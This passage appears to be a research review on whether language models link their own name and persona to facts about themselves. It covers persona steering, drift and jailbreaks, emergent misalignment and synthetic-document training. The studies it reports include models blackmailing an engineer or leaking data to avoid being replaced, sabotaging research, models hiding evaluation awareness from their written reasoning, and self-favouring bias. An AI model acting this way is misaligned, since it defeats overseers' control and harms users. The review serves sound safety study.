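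Danilov and colleagues found that single features can also bring the Assistant back. In Gemma-3-4B, strengthening any one of four features at layer 9 of 34 made the Assistant displace the character that the model was playing. For instance, the model would describe how it might play a dog instead of answering as the dog. Three of the features also worked after the character had replied once, but only when the steering covered part of the next user message. They infer that calling up the Assistant is linked to processing the request. If so, the Assistant would be active early enough to affect the first word of the reply.

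### Drift during a conversation

A model can also move away from the Assistant without steering, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and measured where each reply fell on the axis. The three models mostly stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

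In one such conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of AI mind, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

The persona account therefore has to allow for differences in how active the Assistant is, even if it may be active whenever the model replies. The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just asked. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions and clearly defined tasks kept the models near the Assistant. The German example's question about today's weather is of this kind, so drift is unlikely to be why X would answer it in English.

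Practical questions can reverse the shift away from the Assistant. One jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, but a series of requests for explanations brought it back toward the Assistant. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

The axis measures how far the model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has become. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a character in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more harmful the second tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon was more harmful. Similarly, two assistants called X and Y could be at the same point on the axis and differ in everything their developers had told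 them about themselves.

Danilov and colleagues link drift to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, a set of features that distinguishes the detached Assistant from a character or story the model is acting out. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated these features even when the model had no character to play, and its replies became theatrical. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama moved into it over several turns.

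Models can drift during long sessions, even in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organizations using recorded coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the conversation with a summary did not reliably undo this, but a single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. The paper measured behavior, so it doesn't show whether the models also moved along an internal axis.

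Drift also complicates probing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that stop speaking as a persona even though the conversation still represents it. A probe that detects X mid-conversation might therefore be detecting a character under discussion rather than the one replying.

### Keeping activations within range

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the Assistant becomes too weak. It changes an activation as follows:

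h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h·v measures how far the activation lies toward the Assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If h·v is above τ, the second term is zero and the activation stays the same. If h·v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's usual value and had to apply the formula at several neighboring layers to see a useful effect.

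With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, or roughly half according to Anthropic's published summary. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations about delusions and suicidal thoughts, the capped models responded more cautiously and encouraged contact with other people.

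The result on general knowledge shows that researchers can control the assistant direction without making a model worse at retrieving facts overall, which is useful for planning a test of recall. But the best settings acted on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. If a model retrieves facts about X in earlier layers, changing these later layers would not affect the retrieval.

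### Persona vectors and misaligned characters

Lu and colleagues adapted their method from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. The earlier method automatically produces a persona vector from a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait, such as the tendency to flatter users, or subtract the vector to suppress it.

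Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how well such vectors work. They built vectors for 50 kinds of behavior in Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with a prompt that simply told the model whom to be. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the intended behavior:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
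| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for traits but much worse for people. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but is less able to bring in knowledge that isn't already active. A prompt that says "Marie Curie" gives the model a name it can use to recall her life and work, while the vector provides only an average difference in activations.

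This is discouraging for the persona account, because the German example also requires a model to get from being someone to facts about that person. However, steering made the replies less coherent (an average score of 49, against about 88 for prompting), so some of the gap may come from this incoherence. Bas and Novak also scored general resemblance rather than the use of particular facts. Finally, Llama had no training as Marie Curie, whereas post-training gives X extensive practice at being X.

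*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) suggests why a vector might not bring facts with it. When a model recalls a fact, its upper layers retrieve information that suits the question, and a fixed shift in activations can't reproduce this retrieval. An ordinary model also hasn't learned to use such a shift as a memory. In a related design, where researchers trained the model together with its memory, the shift did carry facts. X may fall between these two cases. It was post-trained with the Assistant persona active, so it could have learned to use that state to look up facts about X. But training would have encouraged this only if some of the training replies depended on such facts.

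Other researchers have looked for characters that training can bring out by accident. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One version of GPT-4o fine-tuned this way suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after this kind of training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered with each one. The feature with the strongest effect responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them less common. According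 to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code but not in one trained on bad legal information.

Adding the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so a persona can change what a model recommends without damaging its knowledge. Wang and colleagues also saw the reasoning model o3-mini change how it described itself as its conduct changed. Before the harmful training, it often described its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. Afterwards, it sometimes described itself as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy persona". This change came from training, not steering.

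OpenAI later looked for features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's message. Strengthening this feature reduced misaligned replies to below 1% in every misaligned model without making the replies incoherent.

The same feature that responds to the start of the assistant's reply is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" where the user addresses the assistant. This is close to what the persona account requires. But OpenAI does not report whether the feature responds to "ChatGPT" in a news article or to "Claude" in a system prompt. In web pages it responds most to instructions and explanations, so it may represent the setting of an assistant giving advice, whatever the assistant's name.

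### Claims of authorship

The self-recognition vector is more closely related to the model's use of "I". To find it, Ackerman and Panickssery compared Llama 3 8B's activations on its own writing with those on human writing, using cases where the model had correctly judged who wrote the text. They then removed any part of the difference that only made words such as "me" or "yes" more likely. They report in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* that steering with this vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim or deny authorship in up to 100% of cases.

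Removing the vector at layer 16 reduced the post-trained model's claims of authorship from about 50% of cases to under 30%, without changing its answers on unrelated tasks. Removal had no effect on the base model, which already could not recognize its own writing. The post-trained model therefore seems to rely on this vector to distinguish its own writing from other text.

Steering with the vector also changed some answers to open-ended questions about identity. Asked for an example of an AI assistant, the unsteered model named Amazon's Alexa, but steering could make it give itself as the example. This connects a sense of "I" with knowledge about AI assistants, which is part of what X would need. However, the evidence is a few sample replies, and the question already mentioned AI assistants, which the weather question doesn't do.

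### Steering and recall in one experiment

All these studies measure how a model describes itself or behaves, or whether it claims a text as its own, but none measures whether it uses facts it learned about its own name. No published study appears to have measured this after strengthening or weakening the Assistant persona. This would be the most direct test of the persona account, because it would change the proposed link between the model and the description and check whether the description still had an effect.

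Researchers could use the same model as in the patching test, trained as X and then on documents about a German-speaking X and a French-speaking Y. If it sometimes answered the weather question in German, they would weaken the assistant direction a little and ask again. Two further questions would show whether the steering had only damaged recall in general:

| Question, with the Assistant weakened | If the persona supplies the name X | If steering damages recall in general |
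|---|---|---|
| What is the weather like today? | Less German | Less German |
| How would X answer a question about the weather? | About as much German as before | Less German |
| Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | About as accurate as before | Less accurate |

The second question supplies the name, so the model only has to recall the description and act on it. The French documents test whether the model was following descriptions of AI assistants in general. It probably was if it sometimes answered in French as well, and both languages became rarer as the assistant representation was weakened.

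Strengthening the Assistant would be less informative than weakening it, because the model's ordinary replies already lie near the Assistant's end of the axis. The steering would have to be mild, since a model pushed far enough to speak in mystical verse may ignore the question. It should also act in layers early enough to affect the recall of facts about X.

If the amount of German stayed the same, the name might still be active, but in a direction separate from the Assistant Axis. Researchers could look for that direction by training two copies of one model to be assistants that differ only in name, X and Y, and subtracting Y's average activations from X's. They could then add this X direction to Y. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) similarly adds a direction from one model to a separate one. If the addition made Y answer the weather question in German, the direction would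 be having the same effect as the name.

The model could also answer in German less often if training had already merged the two facts into "I answer in German", because weakening the Assistant representation might weaken the Assistant's habits too. To rule this out, researchers could leave the description of X out of training and put it in the prompt, for instance in a news article above the weather question. The model then could not have merged the facts during training, and only "I am X" would have to come from training.

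## Training models on documents that describe them

Steering changes a model's activations while it replies. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains the model on texts that describe it. Researchers have another model write thousands of articles, forum posts and reports that state a chosen fact, then train on these texts as if they were ordinary pretraining data. If the texts say that X answers in German, and a model that has learned it is X starts to do so after this training, the description has somehow affected its behavior.

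Training a second copy of the model on the same documents, with X replaced by the name of a competitor, Y, would show whether the name made the connection. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Some existing experiments use documents that describe the model under its own name, and others use documents that describe other AIs, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to serve as controls for each other.

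### Documents that use the model's own name

Hua and colleagues' experiment on Nvidia's Llama Nemotron is the closest in form to the German example. Their training documents stated that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) during evaluation but not in normal use, and that any contact with a certain invented company means an evaluation. After training, the model behaved as described. To add type hints because a prompt mentions the company, the model has to combine both facts. If it relies on its name, it also needs "I am Llama Nemotron".

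However, besides using documents, Hua and colleagues trained the model on its own replies that contained type hints during evaluations, so it practiced the habit directly. The model could also write out its reasoning. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that Montoya and colleagues later used this setup to find replies that had type hints although the reasoning never mentioned an evaluation. Either an unstated link through the name or a practiced habit would produce such replies.

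In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used documents to make models safer. They trained pretrained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small set of general chats. In one test, the model handles a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. With the best mix of documents, the model blackmailed the engineer 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents. Neither the constitution nor the stories covered this scenario, so the model applied a general description to a new case.

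It is unclear how much of this improvement depended on the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues wrote their first stories to change what the model expects of AIs outside the Claude persona, and training on 14 million tokens of them was enough to reduce misbehavior on such tests. Later they added about 12,000 stories in which AI characters handle difficult conversations calmly and set healthy boundaries, which lowered misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test and the other documents. The fall from 65% to 19% is a factor of about 3.4, so stories about AIs in general may account for a good part of it. Using the name in the prompt does affect behavior, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in a similar test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, but that test did not change the training documents.

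Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with chats by rewriting each document as a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but the advantage was small on open-ended questions about values. Their explanation is that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use them from chats. If the assistant in a chat states something the model has never read, the model may learn either that the statement is true or that the assistant makes things up. A developer who wants a model to know that X answers in German would therefore do better to train it on articles that say so than on chats in which the assistant says so.

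### Knowing a description and acting on it

In the Anthropic experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hadn't merely memorized it. But the models were also trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more documents could improve recall and behavior separately.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more difficulty with this method. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about how Gemini has certain traits, and on chats in which the assistant showed them. The documents improved the model's recall of the traits much more than the chats did. But the first models trained on documents could list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, much like the smaller models that Berglund and colleagues tested. The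 team worked on the documents for many weeks before training on them improved behavior on most of the safety tests. They found it helpful to decide which trait each document should show, what Gemini does as a result, and how the reader learns why.

### Documents that change what later training teaches

Chat training after the documents can do more than teach the model to converse. Li, Wichers and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different sets of documents about how the model should behave. Both sets gave the model the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things.

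Both copies were then trained on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were the same, the documents must have caused the difference.

A plausible explanation is that the assistant in the chats has the same cheese preferences as the character in the documents, so the model adopts the rest of that character too. In the same way, the imagined model picks up John's love of football after a developer trains it to like the beach. The shared preferences would link the chats to the documents even if the model hadn't learned its own name. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly, as one would expect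 if the matching preferences helped.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, a company email scenario in which the model learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do something harmful, such as leaking data. Training on documents and then on ordinary chats lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on chats that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. Documents alone were much less effective than the combination.

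The model could also pick up X's German through a resemblance of this kind, without relying on the name. In the cheese experiment, the researchers changed the content of the documents and kept the later training fixed. An experiment that changes only the name is still missing.

### Documents about AI in general

If the generic-AI account is right, descriptions of unnamed AIs should also change a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this most directly. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Before any post-training, they asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in invented situations. In one, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's goals instead of the developers'. The researchers report the percentage of choices that were misaligned.

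| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents for each question in the middle column, so a model could do well there by recalling what an AI did in a nearly identical situation. In the last column, which is the better test, extra text about aligned AIs still had a very large effect, while extra text about misaligned AIs had none. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already describes plenty of rogue AIs, so a model learns little from reading about more of them. This explanation wouldn't apply to a habit as unusual as answering in German.

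These models had no names of their own, so they could not have recognized themselves by name in the descriptions that affected their behavior. Some of the documents gave the AI a name. In one, an AI monitor called Astra has to choose between deception and truth, and chooses truth. If a model can learn how AIs behave from a document about Astra, it may also be able to learn this from documents about X, whether or not it is X.

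The prompts made this easier, though, because they described the model as an AI assistant. That supplies "I am an AI", just as a prompt that mentions Latent's AI supplies a link to Pangolin. The differences between the models persisted after post-training even without a system prompt, but, unlike a question about the weather, the questions still addressed the model as an AI, for example by asking about "your successor model".

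The effect also seems to be confined to situations close to the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to reproduce it in a model the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions fell in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original work.

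In chats, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs mostly behaved as well as the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better. In tests where the model used tools or wrote code on its own, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make alignment a more prominent topic for the model. The plain form of the generic-AI account, in which a model learns to do whatever its training documents describe AIs doing, can't explain these results.

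A coding habit described for AIs in general is a closer parallel to speaking German, but the evidence is thin. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), the documents attributed a type-hint habit to large language models as a group. The models then had to add type hints when a request read as if an AI researcher had written it, and leave them out otherwise. Three of the four models became significantly better at this after further training to be sycophantic. The comparison was between models with and without the sycophancy training, so it doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

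### Documents about an AI with a different name

Donnelly and colleagues came closest to training a model on documents about a competitor. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about the X100 models (unrelated to the X in the German example) of an invented company, Guild AI. According to the documents, an X100 model adds the section sign, §, to its reply whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They then ran the trained model with no added system prompt, with one that stated it was an X100 model, and with one that also stated it was undergoing a capability evaluation. The table shows the share of replies that contained the sign.

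| Type of message | No added system prompt | Told it is an X100 | Told it is an X100 under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Multiple-choice safety questions (SG-Bench) | 0.5% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Messages from real users (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The original Qwen model almost never wrote the sign. After training, it did so on nine out of ten exam questions, even when nothing in the prompt identified it as an X100. The model seems to be following a description of a different AI, as the generic-AI account predicts.

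After training the model on the documents, Donnelly and colleagues trained it on 5,000 sample replies and then on about 31,600 pairs of better and worse replies. The better replies contained the sign if the message came from a test and lacked it if the message came from an ordinary user. Some of these examples had no added system prompt, so the model could have learned to put the sign after exam questions without using anything in the documents about the X100. The documents also said that Guild AI builds the X100 from other companies' models, so even a model that identifies itself as Qwen could infer that it might be an X100.

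After training on the documents alone, and with a system prompt calling it an X100, the model mentioned "X100" in 59% of its written reasoning and the sign in 56%, as it worked out what an X100 should do. Donnelly and colleagues then trained it on versions of its replies from which another model had edited out this deliberation. Under the same prompt, the finished model mentioned "X100" in about 5% of its reasoning and the sign in 0.5%, although the sign still appeared in its replies. With no added system prompt, the name appeared in only about one run in 800.

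After training, the model acted without comment on a conclusion it had previously written out step by step. It may still look up "X100" internally, or it may have acquired the direct habit "I add § to test questions". The system prompts can't settle this, because every prompt that told the model it was under evaluation also told it that it was an X100. For harmful requests, the name alone raised the rate from 0% to 5%. Adding the evaluation notice raised it to 94%, but the notice might have had the same effect without the name.

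### From the behavior back to the name

In the German example, the model has to infer a behavior from its name. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the opposite direction, from behavior to name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about three invented chatbots: Pangolin, which spoke German; Albatross, which answered only yes or no and was always wrong; and Axolotl, which used words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors.

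Imran and colleagues gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies were in German, then asked it for its name and how it behaves. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It failed to identify itself as Albatross or Axolotl when the earlier replies were like theirs, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed to identify itself as any of the three.

Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the success with Pangolin. The model may infer, without writing out the steps, that its replies come from a German-speaking chatbot and then recall which chatbot that is. Alternatively, training may have made the representations of "Pangolin" and of speaking German so similar that activating one activates the other. Only a model that works through the steps could also identify which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. Imran and colleagues suggest this test but did not run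 it.

The control condition matters more for X. With no German replies in the conversation, the model still called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be ChatGPT, and nothing in the new training identified it as Pangolin. Training it to answer questions about other chatbots was enough to change the name it gave. The test question may have resembled the training questions closely enough to prompt a familiar answer, as with Tülu 3's claims about who made other models. Still, a model trained on documents about a competitor could start to identify as the competitor. If the copy trained on documents about Y answered in German, researchers would have to ask it who it was before counting this as evidence that the name makes no difference.

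In the second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. The descriptions of Axolotl made this behavior easier to learn: a model first trained on them reached 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. The first model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round. It then did so less often, apart from a brief recovery in the fifth, even as its replies became more like Axolotl's. By then, at least, the behavior didn't depend on the model calling itself Axolotl. The model may have forgotten the name during the later training, or it may have come to rely on the trained habit instead of the description.

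### The experiments side by side

The table leaves out Baek and colleagues' results, which don't isolate the effect of the documents. "Unclear" means that the published account doesn't settle the point or that the result varied between tests.

| Study and model | AI described in the documents | Demonstrations of the behavior | Name in the test prompt | Written reasoning allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
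| Hua and colleagues, Llama Nemotron | Llama Nemotron | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Type hints during evaluations |
| Kutasov and colleagues, pretrained Claude model | Claude, and AIs in stories | No, general chats only | Unclear | Yes | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini | Yes, in most versions | Unclear | Unclear | Better recall first, better behavior later |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself, name unclear | Cheese preferences only | Unclear | Unclear | Different values from the same chats |
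| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | The model itself, name unclear | Yes, in simple chats | Unclear | Yes | Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, 6.9B models | AIs in general | No | No, but "AI assistant" | No | Misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% on new questions |
| OpenAI, o4-mini-sized model | AIs in general | No | No | Yes | Small effect near the documents, none on average with tools |
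| Donnelly and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | X100 | Yes | Tested both ways | Yes, without mention of evaluation | § on 91% of exam questions without the name, 99.7% with it |
| Imran and colleagues, GPT-4o | Pangolin | No, but examples in the prompt | No, it had to give the name | No | "Pangolin" rose from 49% to at least 84% |

The table doesn't include the combination that the German example requires: documents about the model's own name, no demonstrations, no name in the prompt and no written reasoning. The largest changes in realistic behavior come from models that could reason in writing, so these models may not have needed to link themselves to the name silently.

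### Amount of text, later chats and shared documents

Donnelly and colleagues used about 15,000 documents to teach each of 11 facts, whereas Berglund and colleagues used 300 wordings per chatbot. After 15,000 documents, a model may have seen a description as often as a fact that occurs naturally in its training text. The right baseline would be an invented fact about a singer or a city that the model had read just as often as the description.

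More text doesn't always have much more effect, however. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models given the aligned documents only in the last 1% of training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training. Models given about ten times as many, spread over all of pretraining, did so 13.2% of the time. Li and colleagues kept the amount of text equal and varied only the guidelines it discussed. Documents that explained the reasons for five rules, or broke them into more detailed ones, led to fewer harmful actions than documents that only stated the rules.

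A fair comparison therefore needs documents of the same length and content, but the comparison model in the blackmail experiment was trained on no extra documents. In the OpenAI experiment, both sets of documents, including the set about misaligned AIs, reduced blackmail compared with no documents. Some of the fall from 65% to 19% in the blackmail experiment might likewise come from training on more text about AI ethics, regardless of whom the text describes.

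Chat training after the documents is harder to remove, because a pretrained model needs some of it to converse. In the blackmail experiment, both models were trained on the same general chats, so the chats alone can't explain the difference. But the chats may still have connected the documents to the assistant. They came from the data Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the assistant in them probably sounds like Claude, and a model just trained on many documents about Claude could connect that assistant to the documents by its manner. The effect lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't disappear with the next round of training, but this doesn't show what mechanism was responsible.

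Adding the documents after post-training worked better for Xu and colleagues, but it can damage a model's abilities. Google DeepMind often saw severe losses of ability when training on documents and suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped. Models that had already learned to chat could forget how to use tools, and in a safety test, a model that can't use a tool is easy to mistake for one that refuses to. A model that answered the weather question in broken German, or in no recognizable language, would be similarly hard to interpret.

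The third difficulty is that the documents may give the model other ways to connect X with itself. An article that says X answers in German will usually also say that X is an AI assistant, that a certain company makes it and that people ask it questions. The model also knows some of these things about itself, and any of them could lead it to answer in German. Balesni and colleagues' results make this more likely, since their model did better than chance at combining two facts when a single document contained both. Replacing X with Y throughout would control for the general descriptions, because both versions would contain them. But if the company's name stays in the articles about Y, the model may recognize itself by its maker, and if the name changes along with X, that change could be responsible for any difference in the results. The simplest solution is to leave the company out of both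 versions.

Even then, a difference between the two copies would not show whether the model used the name during the conversation or had already merged the two facts in training.

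## Tests that change the name or ask about it

Researchers can run some tests on a finished model without new documents. In one, they change the name in the model's prompt, which should change its behavior if post-training has tied that behavior to the name. In another, they ask the same question about "you" and about the model's name. The two answers should match if the model has linked itself to the name.

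### The same scenario under other names

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of changing the name on Claude Sonnet 4. In their fictional scenario, an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. The prompt called the AI either Claude or another name chosen at random. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, but it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

They attribute this to a gap in the model's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. A scenario in which an AI acts on its own with tools was unfamiliar, so the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in that story would. The name Claude brings back some of the character the model learned in safety training.

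Another result from Danilov and colleagues makes this more plausible. When Gemma played a character, a core of Assistant features remained, but that core was missing from characters in stories it wrote. A renamed AI might therefore keep much of the trained character if the model treats the name as a role, but lose it if the model treats the prompt as fiction.

The renaming test shows that the trained character is partly tied to the name. But the name was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall its identity. It could read "Claude" and retrieve what it had learned about Claude, just as Berglund and colleagues' models could read "Pangolin" and answer in German. Both the entity-fact account and the persona account predict this behavior.

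A third version of the scenario, with no name, would help separate the two accounts. If the model supplies the name itself, the nameless AI should behave about as well as Claude. If the name matters only when the prompt contains it, the nameless AI should behave more like the ones with random names. Using the names of real competitors would also help, because a random name may sound like a science fiction character and make the behavior worse for that reason alone.

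### Leaving the name out

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* includes a test with no name, but it measures word associations rather than conduct. The model received a list of words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, after each. A score of 1 means the model always favored its own name, and 0.5 means it had no preference. The table gives GPT-4o's scores.

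| What GPT-4o was told | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website, with OpenAI's own system prompt | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Developer interface, no name in the prompt | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Developer interface, "you are ChatGPT" | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Developer interface, told it is the competitor | 0.004 | 0.002 |

OpenAI's system prompt on the website reportedly begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The preference disappeared without that sentence and reversed almost completely with a competitor's name. The link between GPT-4o and the name therefore seems to have come from the prompt. This goes against the persona account, which predicted little gain from the right name and some resistance to a wrong one.

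Mentioning a name was not enough to produce the preference, since "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect. The models also did not need to know anything about the name. When the prompt told them they were Kingo, an invented model, they favored Kingo and its developer, Ramp AI, which was also invented.

With no name in the prompt, both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly associated good words with "me" and "myself". This fits half of the persona account, because the models already had a positive self-association that a name could attach to.

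The assigned identity also affected practical advice. In one test, the models rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a scale of 1 to 7. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. The model had to connect "I am Gemini" with "this chatbot runs on Gemini", although nobody asked who it was. But both facts were in the prompt, as in the guessing game with the secret number.

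GPT-4o is an old model with a weak grasp of its own identity, and models from late 2026 may behave differently. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't switch to favoring GPT when told it was ChatGPT. It scored 0.56 for Gemini against GPT, which is close to no preference. That could be a remnant of its trained identity, or the model could simply favor the word "Gemini" over "GPT".

### Asking about "you" and about Claude

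The second measurement by Kutasov and colleagues comes closest to testing "I am X" on its own. After training models on documents about Claude's constitution, they asked open-ended questions in two forms, one about what "you" think and one about what Claude thinks. The models reported different beliefs depending on the form. The difference remained when the later chat training included replies that followed the constitution closely, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is "still not fully attaching to the Claude persona".

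The question about Claude requires one lookup, while the question about "you" requires the model to get from itself to Claude first. If nothing else differs between the questions, any loss of recall on the second comes from that extra step. Opus 4.5 has had extensive training as Claude, so a lack of practice with the name probably doesn't explain the gap. The entity-fact account predicted a gap of this kind, while the full persona account predicted none. A weaker persona account, in which the name is active only some of the time or only faintly, would still be consistent with the result.

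The gap may even understate the problem, because chat training can teach a model good views directly, without using the name. The model will then give the right answer about "you" even if it has never connected itself to the documents. It could not learn an odd habit like answering in German this way, because the chats never show it.

However, the answers may differ because the assistant has learned to be modest about its own views. If developers train it to avoid pushing opinions on users, it may answer "What do you think?" cautiously but treat "What does Claude think?" as a request for information. The answers could then differ even if the model correctly identifies itself as Claude. If this explains the gap, it should be widest for contested opinions and disappear for neutral facts, such as which language the model answers in.

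The wording could also matter simply because a question about what Claude thinks resembles the many sentences on that subject in the documents, while a question about "you" resembles a chat. Researchers could ask "What do you, Claude, think?", which supplies the name but still addresses the assistant. If the gap closed, the missing name would be the likely cause, and if it remained, the model would be responding to the form of the question.

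Self-flattery is a less likely explanation, though Blandfort and Pawar also found it when models predicted their own ability. The constitution describes an admirable character, so self-flattery should bring a model's answers about itself closer to the constitution, but Kutasov and colleagues' interpretation implies that the answers about "you" were further from it.

### Whether a self-description fits its author

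Both kinds of question above ask the model for a description, which may not match what the model does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares nine models' descriptions of themselves with ratings by people, and the two agree on only one trait, verbosity. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it the most guarded of the nine.

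Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, put self-descriptions to work. Ten models each wrote a description of themselves, and the researchers used it as the system prompt of a different model, the receiver. Author and receiver then made the same 110 choices between two short options, such as whether a nation should help its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest. A fidelity score F compares two sets of choices, with 1 for a perfect match. The gain from the description is

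T = F(author, receiver with the description) − F(author, receiver without it).

On average, the descriptions did not improve the match. DeepSeek V3's description, for example, lowered the match with the receiver GLM-4.5-Air from 0.886 to 0.831. A plain list of the author's answers raised the match to about 0.96, so the receivers could imitate the author.

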